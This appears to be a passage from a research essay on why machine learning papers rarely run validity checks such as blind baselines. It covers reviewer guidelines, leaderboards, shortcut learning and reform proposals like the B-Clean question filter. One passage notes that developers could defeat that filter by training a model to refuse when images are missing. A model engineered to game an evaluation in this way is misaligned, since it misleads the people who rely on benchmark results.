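*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada, July 2026) gives a better view of what reviewers praise. Li and colleagues studied which instructions help a language model review papers. They collected 28,028 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2024, another leading machine learning conference, and rated them on features such as length, references to earlier work, and consistency between the text and the score. They then took 30 reviews from each of the best, middle and worst groups and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn each set into a checklist of what reviewers like and dislike.

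All three checklists include a clear gain over existing methods. In the one drawn from the best reviews, large improvements over well-established methods are "a primary driver for a positive evaluation". The corresponding faults are weak or poorly tuned baselines and missing comparisons with the state of the art.

The checklists also cover where a gain comes from, mainly through ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a method at a time and measure how much the score falls. The middle group's checklist, for example, covers whether an ablation study justifies each component. All three checklists cover whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, but none covers whether the model used the relevant part of its input or could have done as well without it.

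A single language model, Gemini, summarized 90 reviews to produce these three checklists, which are very similar. Good and bad reviewers may look for the same things, but Gemini may also have added ideas about reviewing from its training data.

Li and colleagues' main experiment partly tests this. They asked three open models to score 1,500 ICLR papers from 1 to 10, with different instructions, and compared the models' scores with the average human scores. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical difference between the two and gives extra weight to large differences.

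| Instructions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Official NeurIPS guidelines | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| Checklist from the best reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Same checklist, one point per item | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

If the checklist captured how ICLR's reviewers reach their scores, it should have helped at least as much as another conference's guidelines. It helped two of the models somewhat and made the third slightly worse. Scoring papers by adding up points for each item gave the worst results. Real reviewers presumably give some items far more weight than others, and the models may have misjudged whether papers met them. The checklists are therefore reasonable evidence of what reviewers mention but weak evidence of what decides whether a paper is accepted.

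### Where did the gain come from?

Complaints about missing ablations have a long history. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt list the failure to identify the source of a gain as one of four common faults in the field's papers. Authors often change several things at once and credit the most interesting one, when the gain may have come from something more ordinary, such as more careful tuning of the training settings. In one example from the paper, researchers tuned several language models with equal care, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed newer ones.

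Lipton and Steinhardt were writing about which part of a method raises the score, which an ablation tests by removing parts of the method. A partial-input baseline removes part of the input to test which part the answers depend on. A paper can do either test thoroughly and leave out the other.

HINT, the method that trained a model on the picture regions people had used, shows why an ablation may not be enough. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the same model with and without HINT, and correctly identified HINT as the source of the gain. But training on random regions later worked equally well. Their claim depended on the human cues, but their comparison removed the whole training method. To test the claim, they needed to keep the method and replace the cues.

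Lipton and Steinhardt consider ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and also recommend robustness checks and close study of errors. Reviewers have good reason to ask for an ablation, but the results may not concern grounding.

### What the written rules ask for

The current rules don't tell reviewers to insist on state-of-the-art results. ARR lists "The results do not surpass the latest SOTA" among poor reasons for criticising a paper, and explains that such results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution. A paper might instead make a method more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret. ICLR likewise tells reviewers that a significant paper does not necessarily need state-of-the-art results.

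The rules also require evidence for claims. ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper supports its claims with correct and rigorous results. In its 2025 review form, ICML, the third of the large machine learning conferences, asks whether the evidence is "clear and convincing" and whether the reviewer checked the experimental design. NeurIPS (2026) asks whether theory or experiments support the claims well.

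These rules should cover a paper's claim that its method improves grounding, but they leave the reviewer to realise that an accuracy score doesn't establish it. ARR comes closest to saying this, in a list of common problems in papers. One is treating speculation as a conclusion. Another is concluding from benchmark results that language models "understand" language "without validating that construct", that is, without showing that the benchmark measures understanding. ARR also warns that a few question-answering benchmarks are not the same thing as "reasoning".

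Under a more direct NeurIPS rule, authors who apply existing methods to a new practical problem should analyse why their choices work or fail. This rule applies to few papers, and the general guidelines, which cover most submissions, contain no such requirement.

NeurIPS also makes authors complete a checklist, and rejects papers without one before review. In the NeurIPS (2026) template, authors must state whether their claims match their results, and a "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". They should also reflect on what influences their method's performance. NeurIPS gives the example of a face recognition program that does badly in poor light, which concerns when a method fails, not whether its successes have the claimed cause. The checklist has 16 questions, including ones on error bars, computing resources, licences and the treatment of human participants.

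| Rules | Closest requirement to showing the cause of a gain | Partial-input baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ARR's list of common problems in papers | Support every claim or mark it as speculation; validate what a benchmark measures before claiming "understanding" | Not included |
| NeurIPS reviewer guidelines | Support claims well; explain why choices work, for some applied papers only | Not included |
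| NeurIPS author checklist | Match claims to results; reflect on what influences performance | Not included |

Poliak and colleagues recommended a partial-input baseline only for natural language inference, where the premise can always be removed. Requiring one of every paper would be unreasonable, since many papers have no separate piece of evidence to remove. Conference-wide rules may be the wrong place for such a requirement. Without a rule, whether a reviewer asks for the baseline depends on whether they know the literature on the task.

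ARR's rule against unnecessary experiments might discourage a reviewer from asking for a validity check. Reviewers should list further experiments as suggestions unless the paper's claims need them, in which case they must explain why. The rule protects authors from endless demands, and a blind baseline clearly meets this standard if a paper claims visual understanding. But the reviewer should ask for it early, because when a paper returns to the same reviewers after revision, ARR tells them not to raise new issues unless the revision itself produced contradictory or questionable results.

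### What conferences accept

Reviewers have accepted many benchmark papers without evidence of validity, even though the purpose of these papers is measurement. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences, with a team of 29 experts. Most of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, though many definitions were contested. Only about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability.

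This is stronger evidence than a list of complaints because it concerns what conferences published, but it doesn't establish that reviewers were indifferent to validity. Bean and colleagues looked only at published benchmarks, and the rejected ones may have offered even less evidence that they were valid. Most of the published papers also introduced a test instead of a method, so they had no record accuracy to report.

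Some authors suspect that record results help a paper get accepted. One researcher quoted in LMU Munich's *Comment 265* recommends using the latest neural models and presenting state-of-the-art results to get into a conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The researcher also complains that reviewers respond to an analysis of errors by remarking that the results weren't very good. This is a single anonymous opinion from someone clearly unhappy with the reviews.

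Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers might accept a paper with strong results even when they see its faults. In their account, rapid progress has encouraged the view that strong results excuse weak arguments, and a reviewer may feel unable to reject a paper with impressive numbers. Rejection might not even get the faults corrected, since the paper could be submitted elsewhere to reviewers who may not notice them. This reasoning is plausible, but Lipton and Steinhardt offer it as speculation.

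To establish that a record accuracy score raises a paper's chance of acceptance, researchers would have to compare papers that claim one with otherwise similar papers that don't, including rejected ones. Neither LazyReview nor the studies by Li and colleagues and Bean and colleagues made that comparison. Even a large difference in acceptance rates might not reflect reviewer bias, because a method that beats all its rivals may simply be better.

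NeurIPS has a separate track for validity research on evaluations and datasets, where researchers can submit audits of existing benchmarks and studies of how they fail. The track's reviewers assess whether a new benchmark deals adequately with overfitting, and the instructions for benchmark papers include the sentence "Beating a baseline is not required." This gives researchers a reason to look for shortcuts in other people's work, but a team that submits a new method to the main track can still leave that search to them.

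## How far are leaderboards to blame for the neglect?

Blaming leaderboards for the neglect of validity checks means claiming that researchers would have tested how their models reached their answers more often if there had been no public rankings by accuracy. Almost every branch of machine learning adopted benchmarks, so there is no good comparison group for testing this claim. The evidence is indirect and consists of histories of the field, counts of the qualities that papers praise, a few interviews, and the order of events.

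### Three meanings of neglect

"Neglect" could mean that researchers didn't know models can be right for the wrong reasons, that they knew but nobody required them to check for this, or that they were required to check and gamed the check.

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Torralba and Efros published their tests across datasets in 2011, and the founding paper on visual question answering included a baseline that answered without seeing the image in 2015. By 2021, Liao and colleagues had collected 107 papers on faults in model evaluation, and the same faults recurred across vision, language, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and several other fields. In one medical example, models trained to detect a collapsed lung had learned to look for the chest drain used to treat it. Their performance on clinically relevant groups of patients fell by more than 20% without the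 images that showed drains. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old method beat all the newer ones. In CIFAR-100, a popular image benchmark, a tenth of the test images had duplicates in the training set.

The criticism has grown since then. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the weaknesses of benchmarks, and almost 55% of them date from 2023 or later. Both reviews selected critical work, so they show that researchers had plenty of warning, but not how common the faults are. Individual shortcuts, such as the copyright tags on the horse photographs, escaped notice, but the general problem was well known.

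Researchers have also gamed reasoning checks. Some methods for VQA-CP gained points by exploiting the reversal of its usual answers between training and test data. This shows what can go wrong once people compete on a check, but researchers had chosen to use that test, so the example does little to explain why most papers don't include one.

The remaining explanation, that researchers knew about the checks but did not have to run them, fits the evidence best. Liao and colleagues make a similar point about faults within a single benchmark, such as weak baselines. They say the criteria are well known, but the field has not found or adopted ways to enforce them. In their random sample of papers published at four leading conferences between 2016 and 2021, the 103 papers that used benchmarks tested on an average of 4.1 datasets and used an average of 2.2 metrics. More than 65% tested on three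 datasets or fewer. Anyone who blames leaderboards for the neglect therefore has to explain why known checks stayed optional.

### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) make the most detailed case that benchmarks changed what researchers do. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, government programme managers and executives, and studied archives going back to the 1950s. They also analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, using keyword searches to estimate how fast papers appeared on each of five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013 onwards. The rates for other approaches stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

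Some researchers attribute part of the narrowing of machine learning research to the incentives that benchmarks create. If a paper needs a record score to count as significant, the safest project is to slightly improve the model that holds the record.

The learning curve is an example closer to validity checks. Early machine learning papers often included this graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Tables of final accuracy have since largely replaced learning curves. A learning curve doesn't test grounding, but its decline is an example of a second criterion dropping out of papers as accuracy took over, which the hypothesis predicts.

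The timing suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. DARPA's speech contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods flourished, although researchers ranked them all by accuracy. The narrowing came after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet had almost the same design as a network from 1989, but about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Graphics chips and a huge dataset had made that size practical. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and they also blame large technology companies, which had the data and computers to build ever-larger networks and little reason to explore alternatives.

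The narrowing of methods can't explain the neglect, because the neglect came first. Torralba and Efros found that tests across datasets were already rare in 2011, when neural networks were still out of fashion. Benchmarks are old enough to be the cause, but Koch and Peterson counted methods, not validity checks, so their figures don't directly show whether benchmarks led to the neglect.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large networks did best on accuracy, and judging them in any other way became harder because nobody could easily see how they worked. That may explain why reviewers stopped asking for theory, but it doesn't explain the missing blind baselines, because an experimenter can hide the picture from a network without understanding how the network works.

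### Who decides which leaderboards matter?

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) question whether a leaderboard result can redirect a field by itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, and the field took little notice, but AlexNet's victory weeks after the last of these transformed it.

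They think ImageNet's size was an important part of the difference. Its 2010 contest had about 1.46 million pictures, compared with 19,737 in that year's PASCAL VOC, the older and better established contest. AlexNet's success persuaded researchers that progress would come from more data and computing power. Researchers then judged new models with plenty of both, the conditions that suit deep networks best. Someone who cared more about privacy or energy use might have chosen other conditions and a different winner.

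On this account, leaderboards influence researchers' values, which also determine which leaderboards have influence. If so, accuracy rankings may have become influential partly because the field already cared most about accuracy. The argument rests on one case, so it makes this feedback plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

### What influential papers praise

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure what the field values. They took the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and noted every quality that its authors presented as desirable.

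| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a value. According to Birhane and colleagues, the priority on performance is so entrenched that authors use words like "success" and "progress" to mean accuracy.

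The result for generalisation is more revealing than the one for performance. Authors usually showed that a model generalised by reporting good performance on several datasets or tasks, and they rarely justified the choice. Concern with whether a model works elsewhere could have encouraged validity checks, such as looking for shortcuts, but it usually led to more accuracy scores.

This is good evidence that influential authors advertise accuracy, but weak evidence about why they do, because engineers would probably praise performance even in a field without leaderboards. The study also left out the results sections, where a blind baseline would normally appear, so it can't show how many of these papers included one.

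### Using rankings without trusting them

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) come closer to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis, because they interviewed researchers from different branches of computer science about leaderboards for language models. They recruited the eight participants through the University of Waterloo and by referral.

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants in their study were sceptical of the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven knew that companies can tune models to a fixed benchmark. This is probably less of a paradox than the paper's title implies, because five had known little or nothing about these leaderboards before the study, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues.

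All three researchers in natural language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models, but the two who studied human–computer interaction and the two who worked on computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure. One explained that papers on human–computer interaction can use older models, while papers on privacy are judged on their formal guarantees.

All these researchers have access to the same leaderboards, so the existence of leaderboards can't be enough to create the pressure. The pressure seems to depend on what reviewers in each field expect. But the study included only one to three people per field, so its evidence for this is only suggestive, and it didn't cover whether researchers under less pressure test how their models reach answers. A survey that did would be much better evidence.

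### Critics who built the datasets

Some of the best-known critics had built the datasets themselves, which suggests that leaderboards did not suppress criticism. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh helped create the VQA dataset, then showed that models often gave the same answer to different pictures, and later helped create VQA-CP. Bowman helped create SNLI and then helped expose its artifacts. In 2017 the VQA contest adopted the balanced version of its dataset, which was itself a critique of the original.

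Leading conferences published much of this work and sometimes honoured it. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reports that Koch and three colleagues won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2021 for a study of how researchers reuse datasets. The award came from the conference's separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

These facts are strong evidence against the idea that leaderboards silenced critics, but weaker evidence against the idea that they discouraged ordinary users of a dataset from checking their own models. People who build a dataset have a reason to find its faults, because the repaired version is a new contribution and keeps the benchmark in use. Contest entrants gain nothing from showing that their own model ignores the picture. The criticism was prominent, but it came from a minority. Birhane and colleagues found that the 100 influential papers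 they studied rarely criticised other papers' datasets, and that authors went on using the same ones for years or even decades.

### Hardt's defence of competition

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, data artifacts and inflated impressions of ability, and writes, "All of this is true." He argues that competition on shared test sets nevertheless drove real progress, and that the resulting rankings hold up on new data.

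His best evidence comes from the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which scores fell but the order of the models hardly changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, reports this retest and the same pattern on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, where accuracy fell by 3% to 15%.

Recht and colleagues also used the retest to examine a common charge against leaderboards, that years of competition had fitted models to the peculiarities of one set of test pictures. Improvements on the old pictures became larger on the new ones, whereas they should have shrunk if such fitting were the main cause of the fall in accuracy. When new accuracy was plotted against old, the models lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so a model two points better than another on the old CIFAR-10 test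 was about 3.4 points better on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

Results on other benchmarks are similar. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no overfitting from repeated use of the test sets for MNIST, the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, and more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. So researchers don't seem to climb leaderboards mainly by fitting the test set, at least on popular classification benchmarks.

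But the retest can't reveal shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure. Most shortcuts would also work on the new pictures, and a model that relied on them would keep its place in the ranking.

ImageNot, another of Hardt's examples, is a stronger test because it consists of noisy pictures from the web and resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the improvements from one design to the next were also similar in size. These results are good evidence that the field had found better ways to learn from pictures, but they aren't evidence of grounding, because each network could learn whatever new shortcuts ImageNot contained.

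Hardt's defence also suggests a fairly innocent reason for skipping validity checks. If a researcher only wants to know which of two designs is better, and the ranking usually holds, a check will rarely change the decision. This reason doesn't apply to papers that claim visual or language understanding. It is also weaker for current language models. Hardt points out that some may have been trained on material similar to the test, and that when a benchmark combines many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

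If his claim about progress is right, stricter standards might have delayed something useful, which is awkward for critics. In a 2017 speech that Koch and Peterson describe, Recht and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that rejecting methods that work better because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. His objection is reasonable against demands for a theory first, but it applies much less to blind baselines, because researchers can run them without giving up a method that works.

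### Rival explanations

Competition on accuracy may be part of why models learn shortcuts and why researchers so often fail to look for them. But other explanations lead to predictions that the leaderboard explanation does not.

Ordinary training is probably the main reason that models learn shortcuts. It adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and any pattern that predicts the answer helps, whether or not it is relevant. Models that never competed on a leaderboard should therefore learn shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues weren't trying to set a record when they rebuilt COVID-19 detectors, yet their models still relied on clues to where the X-rays came from. But training doesn't explain why researchers don't check for shortcuts. If anything, knowing that models tend to learn them is a reason to check more carefully.

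If cheap crowdsourcing caused the artifacts, they should depend on how people produced the data and appear before anyone competes on it. Poliak and colleagues' comparison of ten inference datasets fits this well, since their hypothesis-only model gained most on the two whose sentences people had written to match a given label. Low pay may matter less than the instruction to write for a label, because the label could be guessed from GPT-4's sentences even more often than from the crowd workers'. Benchmarks may still be partly to blame for the crowdsourcing. After ImageNet, researchers wanted very large datasets, and Koch and Peterson note that universities could hardly have afforded to label ImageNet without paying workers less than the minimum wage.

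The work of marking relevant evidence could explain why some checks are rare, but not why easier checks also failed to become routine. To test whether a model used the right part of a picture, somebody has to record which part that is, and researchers had such records for only a small share of the VQA dataset. GQA came with such annotations and a proposed grounding score from the start, which fits this explanation. But a question-only baseline needs no annotation, and the VQA contest's organizers still didn't ask entrants for one.

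One possible explanation for the neglect is that researchers have no agreed measure of grounding. They have tested it with methods ranging from attention maps to counterfactual pairs, and the results are hard to compare. Organisers could hardly rank models on a quantity that nobody knew how to measure. But if this explained the neglect, a check would become standard once researchers agreed on how to run it, even if the leaderboard stayed the same. Hypothesis-only baselines are a counterexample. They are simple, and Poliak and colleagues recommended them in 2018, but no general conference rule followed. The disagreement may also be partly a result of the neglect, since researchers have less reason to settle on a measure when nobody requires them to report one.

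Leaderboards therefore seem to deserve little of the blame for shortcuts, and only part of it for the rarity of checks that need a lot of resources. The case against them is strongest for checks that need few resources, where difficulty of measurement isn't much of an excuse either. Even there, reviewers' expectations and habit may have mattered as much, and none of these studies separates the three influences. Contest organisers clearly had influence they didn't use. When they switched to the balanced VQA dataset, entrants had to switch too. The organisers could also have asked for a question-only score, which would have required one more training run from each team.

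## What incentives would make validity checks routine?

Contest organisers and reviewers rarely ask for validity checks, so authors usually decide whether to run them. An author who wants to publish may have a good reason to skip them, and proposals for reform differ mainly in how they would change that incentive.

### An author's choice

In this invented example, a paper claims that a new training method makes a model rely more on images. With accuracy results alone, it has a 30% chance of acceptance. The author could also run a blind baseline, which has a 40% chance of exposing a shortcut. Reporting the shortcut would cut the chance of acceptance to 10%. A reassuring result would raise it only to 32%, because the reviewers weren't expecting a check anyway. An author who runs the check and reports the result either way has a chance of

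$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 32\% = 23.2\%$$

The author is better off skipping the check. With these figures, running it benefits the author only if the risk of finding a shortcut is below about 9%.

An author could also run the check privately and report it only if the model passes. This gives a 31.2% chance of acceptance, the best of the three options, so voluntary reports will tend to show passes. Reviewers might respond by distrusting papers that report no check. If they cut the chance of acceptance for such papers to 20%, always running and reporting the check becomes better than never running it. But an author who has already found a shortcut would still hide it, because reporting it would lower the chance to 10%. To prevent that, papers that report no check must have no better chance than papers that report a failure, or the conference must make the report compulsory.

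A compulsory check wouldn't necessarily make authors worse off on average. If the conference still accepted 30% of papers like this one, papers that passed the check would take the places of those that failed, and their chance of acceptance would rise to about 43%. However, no author gains by running the check before others do.

The other way to encourage the check is to make reporting a shortcut less harmful to a paper's chances of acceptance. If a paper that reported a shortcut still had a 27% chance of acceptance, the author would lose nothing by running the check. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and authors also care about being right and about their reputations.

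### Blind baselines in dataset papers

Dataset builders have less to fear from a blind baseline, because they can repair the questions before publishing. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, did this for PoVisLE, a test of Polish culture and language with 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. While preparing the questions, they gave them to models without the images, then reworded or removed those the models could answer. They also gave models the image and the answer options without the question. If the models were right more than about 60% of the time, the researchers revised the question, for example by writing more plausible wrong options.

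They then reported both baselines for the finished test. The table shows the results for the best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its "thinking" mode.

| Input | Overall | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 71.45% | 65.94% | 83.89% | 64.51% |
| No image | 31.80% | 29.08% | 54.20% | 12.11% |
| No question | 35.84% | 55.99% | 51.54% | 0.00% |
| Random guessing | 16.79% | 0.38% | 50.00% | 0.00% |

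Random guessing scores almost nothing on multiple choice because the researchers rotate the order of the options, and a model has to choose the right one every time. The blind scores, measured without the image, are reassuring because they are close to chance on yes/no questions and far below the full scores on the rest. The scores without the question are less reassuring, and a blind baseline alone would not have revealed the problem. On multiple choice, the model lost only ten points without the question, probably because some wrong options didn't fit the picture.

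No conference rule required the researchers to do any of this. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track list mandatory checks for papers with new datasets. These checks cover a machine-readable description of the data, notes on its biases and limits, access for reviewers and anonymity, but not partial-input baselines. Most authors could add such a baseline with a single extra run of models they are already testing, and reviewers could easily confirm that it was there.

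The easiest way to game such a rule would be to choose a model with a low blind score. On PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and the Qwen model scored within five points of each other with the images, but without them Claude scored 4.35% and Qwen 29.08%. A rule should therefore require the highest blind score among several models. For a large dataset, it should also require the score of a blind model trained on the dataset's own questions, which can learn the question writers' habits. Even then, the baseline would describe the dataset, not the methods that other researchers later test on it.

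### Putting the check into the score

Entrants can't skip a validity check if the ranking depends on it. The simplest way to do this is to rank models by pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. The organisers have to make the change, and most of the work is finding the second picture. The VQA contest had already done that work when it adopted the balanced dataset. Pair accuracy gives no credit to a model that repeats the usual answer for both pictures, but entrants may look for regularities in how the organisers built the pairs, as they did with the reversed answers in VQA-CP.

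Filtering is cheaper because it needs no new pictures. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which starts from a benchmark $B$ and the $n$ models to be compared:

1. Give every model all the questions without the images and without mentioning that the images are missing. Let $B_i$ be the set of questions that model $i$ answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly, which leaves $B \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n)$.
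3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one. Then remove whatever else that model can answer.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied the procedure, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
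|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The result depends heavily on which models take part, and on how many. MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of them right. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on

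$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

of the questions. B-Clean would therefore discard more than half of a perfect benchmark by luck alone, and with ten models it would discard about 94%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, the removal of three quarters of MMMU-Pro doesn't show that three quarters of its questions were faulty. The filter that Yuan and colleagues used for *MMGist* is less sensitive to luck, because it averages many answers from several models before discarding a question.

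The scores that remain are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The way the questions were selected can explain this. GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image, so whenever it can't read the image and repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which models took part in the filtering and are suitable only for comparing those models. A model left out of the filtering would have an unfair advantage, because the test would still include the questions it could answer blind. A public leaderboard would have to filter the questions again and rescore every model whenever a new one was added. Even among the original three models, small differences mean little. GPT-5.1 fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the filtered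 MMMU-Pro by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

Developers could weaken the filter by training a model to refuse to answer when an image is missing. Users would welcome that behaviour, but the filter would then have no blind answers from that model to remove. Questions the model could have answered from the text would stay in the test unless another model answered them correctly without the image. The optional third step offers some protection, since the text-only model takes no images and so wouldn't refuse for lack of one.

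### Keeping the test questions secret

Asadi and colleagues also recommend private or regularly renewed benchmarks, because public test questions end up in training data. In one of their experiments, Gemini 3 Pro was tested on two benchmarks without the images, and it scored higher when the instructions named the benchmark. This suggests that it had learned something about those tests.

A secret test also limits how much entrants can gain by trial and error. Reiter, in *I dont like leaderboards*, complains that many authors know the public test data well enough to tune their systems to it, and that someone who tries a thousand small variations will eventually get a good score by luck. He thinks a well-run shared task avoids both problems, because participants don't see the test data before they submit and somebody else does the scoring. This is one researcher's opinion, but the reasoning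 is sound. However, the organisers have to keep running the evaluation for as long as anyone uses the benchmark.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop models from using shortcuts, however. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions took first place on held-out questions, because these resembled the public training questions closely enough for the same clues to work. Secrecy can even make shortcuts harder to find, since outsiders can't inspect the questions for telltale wording. Organisers who keep a test private should therefore publish its blind scores themselves. Kołos and colleagues came close to this when they released 406 of PoVisLE's questions, held back the other 1,960 and published the blind scores for the held-back part.

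### What a checklist can change

A conference can reach thousands of authors at once by adding a line to its submission form. The best evidence on whether this works comes from code sharing. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, with a code policy, a checklist and an open challenge to reproduce accepted papers.

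| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and a factor in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required for accepted papers that test a new algorithm | 40% | 74.4% |

Only the checklist was compulsory, so the figures don't show what a mandate to share code would do. They suggest that a clear expectation was enough to change what many authors did within a year. There was no comparison group, though, and ICML's high figure suggests code sharing was already spreading. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

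Getting authors to run a blind baseline would probably take more pressure than getting them to share code did. Sharing code takes some work and worries companies with trade secrets, but it rarely gets a paper rejected. Papers with code at submission received higher scores from reviewers, though careful authors may just be more likely to share their code. In the invented example, the author avoids the check because it might reveal a shortcut, and encouraging authors to run it doesn't remove that risk.

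The programme also shows that authors can satisfy a checklist without changing much. Authors marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although they said that 87% of submissions clearly defined the statistics they reported. Reviewers confirmed that code was provided for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

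If a paper claims that a model uses a particular input, a better item on the form would ask for the model's accuracy without that input. Current conference rules don't include this question. An author could still write "not applicable", but a reviewer could easily challenge that answer next to a claim about visual understanding. Reviewers would also be more likely to read a single number than a program. In 2019, they reported that code was available in 5,298 cases and looked at it in 2,255.

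### Judging papers by their claims

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts a paper if the evidence supports its claims and some readers would find it interesting, even if it doesn't set a record score. Authors therefore have less to lose by reporting unfavorable findings. The author in the example could report the shortcut, withdraw the claim about images and still publish what remained.

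The standard is hard for reviewers to apply, because they have to notice which evidence a claim needs. Authors can also avoid validity checks by claiming only higher accuracy, which they can support with accuracy scores alone. That would at least be honest, but it wouldn't lead to more checks.

Authors may also prefer a conference paper because it brings more attention. Conferences have started to reduce this advantage by letting authors present journal papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 64 papers from TMLR for presentation at its December meeting. ICLR requires TMLR papers to have a special certification, among other conditions, and limited the number of journal papers presented in 2026 to 150.

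*Position*, an opinion paper published at ICML (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), proposes changing what conference reviewers look for. It argues that a paper's main contribution should be an idea about how a system works, rather than a score or a theorem. The idea should predict a "signature", a pattern that would appear in a real model if the idea were right. Researchers would then design an experiment to look for that pattern and include a negative control, a case in which the pattern should not appear.

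His hypothetical example is the idea that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. If this is true, the generated text should become more similar to the prompt as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 words or word fragments. The control is an older kind of network without the attention mechanism that supposedly causes the effect. Reviewers would judge whether the predicted pattern appears, without demanding the latest models or a better score.

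The HINT study reported a signature, a closer match between the picture regions that influenced the model's output and those that people had used. But it did not include the negative control of training on the wrong regions, which later undermined its claim. A reviewer who followed Diaz-Rodriguez's advice would have had a reason to ask for that control before publication.

Diaz-Rodriguez discusses the main objection, that authors can tune a targeted experiment until it confirms their story, perhaps without realising it. A shared benchmark is harder to manipulate this way because the authors don't choose the test. He replies that explicit predictions and negative controls can make targeted experiments at least as rigorous. That seems right if the authors commit to both in advance, but he doesn't require them to. Overworked reviewers would also find it harder to judge whether a control is fair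 than to compare two scores. But small experiments on simple models would be enough, so researchers without large computers could compete on more equal terms.

### Credit for finding faults

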